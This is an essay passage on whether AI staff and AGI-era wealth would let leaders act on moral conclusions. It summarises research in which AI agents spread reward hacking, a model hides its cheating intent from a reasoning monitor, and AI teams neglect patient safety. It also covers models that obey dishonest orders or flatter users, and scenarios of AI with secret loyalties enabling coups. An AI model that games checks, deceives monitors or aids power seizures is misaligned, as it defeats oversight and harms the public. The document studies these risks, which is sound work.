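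Some laws have worked too. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and found 63 cases in which a sharp fall in emissions followed. Successful governments usually combined several measures, such as a tax and a subsidy. Britain, which got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012, charged power stations extra for burning it and closed its last coal-fired station in 2024.

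### Britain's Climate Change Act as a commitment device

Britain passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with support from all the main parties and opposition from only a handful of MPs. The Act originally required an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, and Parliament raised this to net zero in 2019. Ministers must set a limit on emissions for each five-year period about twelve years before it starts. An independent committee advises on the limits and reports every year on whether the government is on track, and ministers must reply.

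The Act makes it harder for ministers to put off the work quietly. A minister who had only made a speech about 2050 could do nothing and leave a successor to explain the lack of progress. Under the Act, campaigners can take the government to court. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the limits were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. Britain met its first three limits, which ran to 2022, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. However, the financial crisis and the pandemic made some of those limits easier to meet, and emissions from making the goods Britain imports are counted in other countries.

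But a majority in Parliament can repeal the Act at any time. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do so if her party won the next election. She argued that the Act had made energy more expensive, but Ward disputed her case in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025). Reform UK, now a major force in British politics, also opposes net zero (Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*, 2026). The Labour government has kept the Act, but during a global energy crisis its October 2026 budget set "a new course on energy" with low bills as the priority (Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026*, 2026).

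The committee that advises ministers estimated in 2025 that reaching net zero would cost Britain an average of 0.2% of national income a year until 2050. That is a fifth of what 48% of British people told Andre and colleagues they would give. If the estimate is right, the agreement behind the Act is breaking down over a fairly small cost, although heating costs matter much more to a poor family than the average suggests.

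A constitution can bind governments more tightly. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ordered the government to strengthen its climate law, because the law left too much of the burden to people after 2030. A German government would need two-thirds of both chambers to change the constitutional article the court relied on. Yet in 2024 parliament loosened the law by ending binding yearly targets for individual sectors, such as transport.

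Physical changes may last longer than either kind of law. If Britain repealed the Act, nobody would rebuild the coal-fired power stations, because they could not compete. Wind farm owners hold contracts that guarantee their prices for fifteen years or more, and a government that broke these contracts would have to compensate them and would frighten other investors. A leader who fears what her successor will do might therefore do better to build and transfer things while in office than to pass a law about what later governments must do.

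Commitment devices also preserve mistakes. If the British government had committed to a particular fuel or technology in 2008, when solar power was still very expensive, it might have chosen badly. The Act avoided most of this danger by setting an emissions target without prescribing how to meet it.

### How much would carry over to a world with AGI

Cheap technology achieved much that moral agreement alone had not. This is encouraging for other problems where cost is the obstacle. If AI made a malaria vaccine cost a cent, even governments that cared very little about foreigners might pay for it. AGI could also complete much of the task governments set themselves in 1992 by making clean energy and carbon dioxide removal far cheaper. The leaders who cared most could help by paying for the early, expensive versions, as Germany did.

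Solar panels became profitable, but no invention could make it profitable to give away most of a country's surplus. Norway's oil industry is a better guide, because the obstacle there is that people do not want to lose a large income.

In other respects a gift would be easier than climate policy. Cutting emissions means replacing cars, boilers, power stations and steelworks, which upsets many of the people who own or use them. A government with $100 trillion could send $500 billion abroad without making anyone at home replace anything. It could also act alone. The medicine it paid for would cure patients even if no other country contributed, whereas one country's emissions cuts barely affect the temperature.

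Climate policy also had an advantage that later moral conclusions may lack. Scientists could measure the warming, and countries that disagreed about nearly everything else could accept a target in degrees. If philosophers or AI advisers concluded that some kinds of software can suffer, or that distant future people matter as much as living ones, no measurement could confirm it. Companies with money at stake could then spread doubt much more easily than Exxon did.

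## Whether AI staff would carry out leaders' moral decisions more faithfully

AI staff might lose much less of a president's instructions than human officials do. If each of the six levels of management between her and the malaria clinics lost 1% of the content instead of 10%, about 94% would reach the clinics instead of about half.

In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is optimistic about companies whose workers and managers are all AI. Such a company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, as many times as its computing budget allowed. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review all the code and handle all the negotiations, and a central AI would learn from everything they saw.

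Patel thinks this would end the principal–agent problem inside the company, because every employee would work only for Google's profits. The argument applies equally to curing malaria. An AI purchasing officer has no pension to protect and no reason to wait for the next election. The president could give a million AI officials the same instructions at the same moment, and have other AI systems read everything they wrote. She could also run the programme from the capital with less risk of blunders. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI can record local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, such as which road to a clinic floods in June, and that this changes where in an organisation control works best.

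Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and a footnote makes a large exception for outside shareholders. They would know as little about the company as they do now, while its AI managers would know everything, so the agency problem between the two groups would get worse. A chief executive who wants to act on a moral conclusion but has unwilling shareholders might welcome this, but a dishonest chief executive would welcome it too.

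Copies of one AI official would also share its mistakes. If a thousand copies misunderstood an instruction in the same way, no clinic would get the right drugs, whereas some clinics still would if a thousand human officials each misunderstood it differently. Better staff cannot help the president if the upper house refuses her the money.

### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models behave as well in teams as they do alone. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient.

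Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14. No program could treat all 28 within the budget, so the agents had to choose between patients' lives and the budget.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job. In others a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, with all nine running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other advanced models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones.

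The agents in a team all had the same goals, so conflicting interests cannot explain the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts, and it found that teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, and less likely to fix it after seeing that it would miss patients. Each programmer had finished its own part and treated the rest as someone else's responsibility. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, and differences in testing the program, noticing the problem and fixing it accounted for 84% of that gap.

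A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, produced smaller gaps. Mythos Preview did best this time, with a gap of 3 points, so a government could not assume that a team that did well on one job would do well on another. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap than it did in the first task.

The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down what safety required. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The study covered only Anthropic's models, but the remedy is easy enough to try with others. A president could make one AI official responsible for whether malaria patients recover and let it overrule the purchasing office, though she would have to trust that official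 a great deal.

### How cheating spreads between agents

AI officials have no careers to protect, but they may still try to satisfy whoever checks their work instead of doing the work properly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code or report the test, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

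Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' code. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Catching the cheats was only partly effective. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also cites earlier work in which developers tried to train a model not to cheat by penalising it whenever a monitor saw an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid the intention. A president who relied on her AI officials' notes could be misled in the same way.

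In the malaria programme, an AI official might record bed nets as delivered as soon as the lorry left the warehouse. If the ministry's software accepted the entry, thousands of other AI officials might do the same by the end of the week, and the president would see a report of complete success. Human officials also falsify figures, but the practice usually spreads more slowly among them.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and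 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a government that chose its AI staff carefully might largely avoid the problem.

### Dishonest orders and staff who refuse

If developers fixed all these faults, AI staff would do exactly what leaders told them to do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the instructions are dishonest. In one version of the experiment, participants wrote instructions for a person or a language model to report die rolls for them, and earned more money when the reported rolls were higher.

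Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than people to obey an outright instruction to cheat, though people did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. Explicitly forbidding this kind of cheating reduced the machines' obedience but usually did not eliminate it. The stakes were small, and newer models may refuse more often. Still, a leader who replaced human staff with models like these would lose many of the people who might have refused.

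This matters most in government. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Officials also fear prosecution, whereas an AI that cares only about its boss doesn't fear it for itself.

Refusing an order can help even when someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within ten months.

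But staff also resist good orders. In July 1948 President Truman ordered equal treatment for all races in the American armed forces. Army leaders objected, and the army kept some segregated units until 1954. An obedient AI army could have carried out the order in a week.

Whether refusal does more good than harm depends on how bad the worst orders are. Suppose a leader gives 100 important orders, of which 95 are good and five are bad, and human staff block 10% of the good orders and 60% of the bad ones. On average, they stop three bad orders and 9.5 good ones. Refusal then does more good than harm only if the average bad order does more than about three times as much harm as the average good order does good. Imprisoning the opposition would easily be that harmful, but building an expensive palace might not be.

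Post-AGI wealth would make both good and bad orders matter more, because the same leader could pay to cure a disease or to keep everyone under surveillance for life. The best staff would be more selective about which orders they block. If AI staff blocked the same three bad orders but only 1% of the good ones, they would be better than human staff at both tasks. Developers can at least try to build AI staff like this, but somebody has to decide which orders count as bad.

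### What developers tell their models to do

At present, AI developers decide what character an AI has. In an interview, Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares designing that character to choosing the personality of the whole world's workforce. He describes a range from a completely obedient tool, like a hammer, to an AI with goals entirely its own.

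Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published rules that fall between these extremes. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should treat operators, the businesses that use it, much like a fairly trusted employer. It should follow odd instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate reason. It may refuse to take part in serious wrongdoing, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not sabotage or deceive the people overseeing it. Anthropic also wants Claude to see itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

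The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. The model should obey the law, but it should not take it upon itself to enforce law or morality. OpenAI also rules out using its models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life.

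Microsoft released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026 and wants it to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

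All three sets of rules would let AI staff deliver malaria drugs that the legislature had paid for. The rules would matter more if the president ordered the payment after the legislature had refused it. Claude would have to consider whether she was using her power legitimately, which depends partly on whether she was acting openly and whether courts and voters could still hold her to account. OpenAI's models would have to consider whether the payment was legal. Microsoft's models could not deliver the drugs if a rule forbade it, no matter how many patients needed them.

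A rule requiring AI to stay under human control cannot prevent abuses of power unless another rule specifies which humans may give which orders. For example, a general who used obedient AI troops to stage a coup would be keeping them under human control.

A leader who buys AI staff also gets the supplier's rules. The Pentagon objected when Claude's restrictions stopped the model from doing what government users asked. If the supplier's values differ from the leader's, every AI official she employs may resist the same order, whereas human officials would disagree among themselves. A government could avoid the supplier's restrictions by training its own AI, but its citizens would lose any protection those restrictions gave them. MacAskill suggests that an AI constitution written jointly by several countries would be less likely to make the AI loyal to one head of state.

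MacAskill would like AI to have a broad, uncontroversial concern for others, without promoting a particular moral view. Wiblin replies that many people would find it creepy if an AI weighed their requests against its own plans to improve them as people. Another difficulty is that AI officials with conventional moral views might resist true but unfamiliar moral conclusions as stubbornly as human officials would. They might do so, for example, if the president concluded that the country should spend half its surplus on the welfare of wild fish.

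### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose the law as a better limit on obedience than a developer's values. What they call an "AI henchman" is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for the principal, like a drug smuggler who drives within the speed limit. A law-following AI is also loyal, but it refuses illegal orders even if nobody would find out.

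Under their proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. A government might have to show that an agent reliably follows the law before using it for sensitive work. Human agents already have similar limits. Employees do not have to obey unlawful instructions, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duty of good faith.

The law has some advantages over a company's own list of values. Elected legislatures make much of it, people mostly agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. But the law can be unjust, and a law-following AI working for a Mississippi school board in 1950 would have kept black children out of white schools. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law to permit an order before giving it.

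Developers might not be able to build such an AI reliably either. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) examines the technical obstacles, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current methods of controlling AI often fail.

Law-following AI could also make fiduciary duty stricter even if the law stayed the same. Much corporate generosity depends on the gap between what directors are supposed to do for shareholders and what courts will enforce. An AI told to obey the law would need guidance on which standard to apply.

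Suppose a board wants to give $10 billion to disease control abroad, and its AI staff estimate that the resulting goodwill would be worth $2 billion to the company. A court would almost certainly allow the gift. But an AI that applied the stricter standard would conclude that the gift cost shareholders $8 billion, and might refuse to pay it. Even a less strict AI might refuse to state that the company would recover the full amount, and its estimate would be on file for any shareholder who sued.

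O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal could avoid this problem. They care most about central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and think the case for their proposal is strongest in government. They would also let AI agents take some actions that might turn out to be illegal. Otherwise, AI staff could block almost any unusual gift, because a lawyer can nearly always think of an argument against it.

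### A $100 billion gift of doubtful legality

Suppose the ordinary Delaware company discussed earlier makes $1 trillion a year in profit. On a Tuesday, its chief executive decides to give $100 billion to disease control in countries where the company has no customers. He wants the money sent by Friday, before the board meets, and recorded as marketing.

The company's lawyers think there is a 30% chance that a gift of this size is unlawful. The order has much more serious problems, because the chief executive has no authority to spend $100 billion without the board, and calling the gift marketing would deceive the shareholders.

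| | Human staff | Obedient AI | Law-following AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive wants the money sent before the board meets | Probably stall and call a lawyer | Sends it | Refuses and offers to prepare a proposal for the board |
| He wants it recorded as marketing | Some agree and some refuse | Records it as marketing | Refuses |
| The board approves an honest version | Carry it out slowly, and perhaps not in full | Carries it out in full | Carries it out if the legal risk is within its limit |
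| His successor wants $100 billion sent to a relative's company | Some refuse or tell the press | Sends it | Refuses |

The chief executive could not be sure what his human staff would do. The treasurer might admire him and send the money, or might fear a lawsuit and find reasons to wait. Even after the board approved the gift, managers who wanted the money for their own departments could delay it for years.

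Obedient AI would get medicine to patients fastest. By the time shareholders sued, the charities might have spent much of the money, and no chief executive could repay $100 billion. But the company would then have a system that would send $100 billion to anyone its chief executive named. Shareholders who understood this would demand much tighter controls on him, which would also block later gifts made honestly.

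A law-following AI would refuse the order as given, but could help him achieve most of what he wanted. It could write the board an honest paper about the gift and its legal risks. It might suggest giving $10 billion a year for ten years, which would come to the same total and be much safer in court, although some patients would die waiting. It could also draft a proposal for shareholders to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors would have more freedom to give.

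If the board approved the full $100 billion anyway, the payment would depend on how much legal risk the AI could accept. The lawyers put the risk at 30%, so the AI would refuse to pay if its limit were 20% and send the money if its limit were 40%. Human lawyers and treasurers make similar judgements today, but they set their limits separately, and a determined chief executive can look for a bolder lawyer. If one developer supplied the AI staff of most large companies, its choice of limit could determine how much all of them gave away.

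## Whether AI would free leaders from voters, shareholders and rivals

A leader whose AI staff carried out every order would still have to satisfy voters or shareholders and keep up with rivals. AI could loosen these constraints by making leaders less dependent on other people. It could also help leaders persuade those people or reach agreements with them.

### The price of staying in power

According to selectorate theory, how leaders stay in office depends on whom they have to satisfy. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs. In a democracy it may be millions of voters, while a dictator may need only a few hundred generals, officials and businesspeople. Harvard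 Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the theory, explains that leaders give the coalition just enough to stop its members from defecting to a rival.

Suppose a country has 20 million adults and a budget of $100 billion. A rival promises to share the whole budget among a new winning coalition, but the leader's supporters can't be sure of a place in it if they change sides. If every adult has an equal chance of a place, changing sides is worth $5,000 on average, whatever the coalition's size. To keep each supporter, the leader has to match that, either with cash or with hospitals that cost $30 billion in total and are worth $5,000 to every adult.

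| | Coalition of 1,000 | Coalition of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching the rival in cash | $5 million | $50 billion |
| Cost of matching the rival with hospitals | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Cheaper choice | Cash | Hospitals |
| Left for the leader to spend | $99.995 billion | $70 billion |

This example is much simpler than the full theory, but it shows why leaders with small coalitions buy support with private rewards, while leaders with large ones provide public services. The leader with 1,000 supporters also has more left over and could spend nearly all of it on curing malaria abroad or on palaces.

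King Leopold II of Belgium needed the support of a larger coalition in Belgium than in the Congo. In Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament, which restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote during his reign. In the Congo, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed little more than a private army and a few associates. His regime there used forced labour and killings to extract rubber, and millions of people died.

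Critics point out that coalition size is hard to measure separately from democracy, so some of the benefits the theory attributes to large coalitions may instead come from free elections or a free press.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil money lets a government pay its supporters without taxing many people. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They tracked each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and did not find that growing reliance on oil made governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that had gone to foreign companies.

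Oil revenue may matter most when a government is in danger. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, leaders who fear a revolution can either improve public services or restrict freedoms that help people organise, such as freedom of assembly. Leaders are more likely to choose restriction if their money comes from sources that require little work from their citizens, such as oil or foreign aid.

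Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so oil wealth does not inevitably free leaders from voters. Some oil monarchies have also given unusually large amounts of foreign aid. The World Bank's *Arab Development Assistance* (2010) estimated that Arab donors, mainly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, gave an average of 1.5% of their combined national income between 1973 and 2008, about five times the rate of the main donor countries. Much of this aid went to other Arab states and served diplomatic aims, but the rulers could give it without winning an election.

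### A government that lives on AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to affect governments in a similar way. States invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, governments would have less reason to do either. A general strike today would cost most governments a large part of their revenue, but it would cost them only 1% if human work provided only 1% of revenue.

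Citizens could still vote, and voting can protect people whose work the state does not need. Retired people, for example, receive generous pensions in many democracies. But they live among workers and soldiers whom the government cannot risk angering, and who have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

Sharing the wealth from AI might not keep governments answerable to their citizens. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution can also weaken citizens, because people who live on government payments no longer have economic influence over the state, which has a great deal over them. A government could threaten to cut off protesters' income. This would be harder if citizens directly owned shares in AI companies, though a government that controlled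 the police and courts could still confiscate the shares.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers three ways a leader could do without a coalition. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build secret loyalty to that person into the next generation, which would pass the loyalty on to later systems and eventually to the army's robots. Or a few people could keep the best AI for planning and hacking to themselves. Past coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army did not intervene.

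The loyalty can arise without a plot. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with another country. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. Nobody notices the ambiguity until the head of state gives an illegal order.

After a successful coup, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped. Davidson and colleagues want to prevent such coups by having armies buy AI from several suppliers, auditing models for secret loyalties and making sure that nobody can command enough military AI to stage one. In selectorate terms, these measures stop the coalition from shrinking. They would stop a president from imprisoning the legislature, but also from ignoring it to save malaria patients. That restriction is reasonable because the rules must also apply to future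 presidents, whose intentions nobody can know yet.

### What kind of person would win such power

A leader's character matters more when fewer people can object. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) compared countries' economic growth before and after leaders died in office. The change affected growth most in autocracies, where growth rose after some deaths and fell after others. Freeing a leader from voters therefore makes both very good and very bad results more likely.

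The results may not balance out, because seizing power attracts some people more than others. Suppose 100 people could stage an AI-enabled coup, and ten of them are ruthless. If half of the ruthless people and 2% of the others try it, we should expect five attempts by ruthless people and 1.8 by the others. If all attempts are equally likely to succeed, almost three-quarters of the new rulers will be ruthless, compared with a tenth of the people who had the chance.

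A dictator would first have had to be willing to overthrow a government, which weakens the hope that even a dictator would work out what is valuable and then pursue it. A ruthless dictator might still become generous once secure, but if not, nobody could do anything about it.

Other ways of gaining power might favour better people. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, point out that people who care about others far in the future have a reason to save more, so their share of the world's wealth might gradually grow. But selfish people and fanatics can be patient too, and the most important decisions may come too soon for saving to make much difference.

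### Advisers who agree with the leader

AI could give every leader an adviser that knows more moral philosophy than any professor. But a president could choose one that shares her views, as politicians already do with human advisers, and ask it how best to make the country great without ever asking whether that should be the aim.

AI systems also tend to flatter people who have not asked for flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who talked to a flattering version were about 25% more convinced they were right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a less flattering one. They also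 trusted their chatbot more.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar with political subjects such as gun control. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their opinions, and people tended to see the chatbot as unbiased. The participants were ordinary people, but presidents already have staff who are afraid to contradict them.

Developers can train models to disagree, and a legislature could give the president an AI adviser that she did not choose and could not adjust. She could ignore its advice, but if the adviser published it, she would at least have to explain why.

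### Whether honest advice could win over voters and shareholders

Leaders who could persuade voters would not need to be free from them. In the earlier re-election model, a president who convinced voters that the gift was right would lose fewer votes by making it.

AI can change political opinions, usually by a modest amount. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar conversations before elections in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

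*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain and found larger effects. A model optimised for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A president who insisted on honesty might therefore persuade fewer people than an opponent who did not.

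Changing the opinions people report on a scale is also easier than getting them to give up money. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran a contest to find a philosophical argument that would persuade people to donate. Study participants had a chance to win $10 and decided how much of it to give away. Those who read the winning argument gave an average of $3.98, compared with $2.58 among those who read something unrelated. If an argument increased the main donor countries' aid by the same proportion, that aid would rise from 0.26% to 0.40% of their income. The increase would help a great many people, but the total would still fall far short of giving away most of a surplus.

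Stranger moral conclusions would be harder to explain. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. A leader who wanted to spend half the country's surplus on the welfare of wild fish might eventually persuade voters, but probably not before the next election.

Shareholders may be easier to persuade, because a few large institutions cast many of the votes. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would replace outside advisers on American shareholder votes with its own AI system. A board with a good case for a gift might persuade a few institutions using such systems much faster than it could persuade millions of people. But legal duties would still bind pension trustees, however convincing they found the case.

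Managing people is also different from persuading them. If a government controlled the chatbots that most citizens used and adjusted them until 60% supported the gift, it would have a majority, but the citizens would not really have consented.

### Agreements that rivals could check

AI might ease the security dilemma by helping states check each other's behaviour. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that China might let the United States lead the development of superintelligence in return for a credible promise to share power and benefits and to respect China's sovereignty. Each side could check the other by tracking its computer chips and AI researchers.

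MacAskill argues that both countries should prefer this to a race, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. This is true for leaders who care less about further gains as they get richer. But the two options give the same amount on average, so a government that wants as many resources as possible has no reason to prefer the safer one.

Catching broken agreements quickly matters more when economies grow fast. Suppose two equally rich states would each double in size every year if they reinvested all their income, but they agree to give half of it away and grow by 50% instead. If one secretly reinvests everything for a year, it will have 57% of their combined wealth. If inspectors catch it after a month, it will have only 50.6%, and the other state can stop giving before it falls far behind.

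The gifts would be fairly easy to verify, because foreign hospitals could confirm that the medicine had arrived. Proving that a state has no hidden weapons is much harder. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI inspector could in principle read all of a rival's military records, report only whether the rival had kept the agreement, and then be deleted to protect the rival's other secrets.

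But each side would have to trust the inspector. If a state gave the inspector the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues worry about, it could cheat and learn its rival's secrets at the same time. MacAskill also doubts that governments could easily enforce limits on software, since it leaves few physical traces. Limits on new power stations or chip factories would be easier to check.

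Detecting a violation does not stop it either. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty with strict inspections. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 and withdrew five years later with the dispute unresolved.

AI might make promises harder to break by carrying them out automatically. Two states could put a tenth of their wealth under the control of an AI that would pay for hospitals even if later governments objected. If the states chose badly, though, it might be impossible to stop the payments. MacAskill therefore recommends agreements that expire unless the parties renew them. Countries set up Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements in the 1960s, and negotiated permanent ones only after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United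 States in the network.

### The dispute among AI company leaders in November 2026

If AI became better than people at running things, leaders might want it to make the decisions as well as do the work. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Dario Amodei saying in February that people would want AI to decide in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

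Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had mixed views on letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought limits might be needed on how independently AI builds its successors.

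Executives at other companies had already spoken against giving up control, without naming Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Sam Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI but was giving his own views, criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably take over running companies and governments. He admitted that he could be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*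 (2026)).

The executives disagreed less than their language suggested. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman's position resembled Amodei's. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products, and Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Their companies all sell AI that does more and more work without supervision and have a commercial reason to reassure the public.

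Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but would be hard to apply to the malaria programme. An AI would be completing a task if it chose which clinics to supply first, and governing if it decided to spend $500 billion on foreigners instead of citizens. If the president told it to spend the surplus wherever it would do the most good, she would be delegating the moral conclusion as well as the administrative work.

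On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody settles those questions,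 a company that kept to the limit would have to trust its rivals to do the same.
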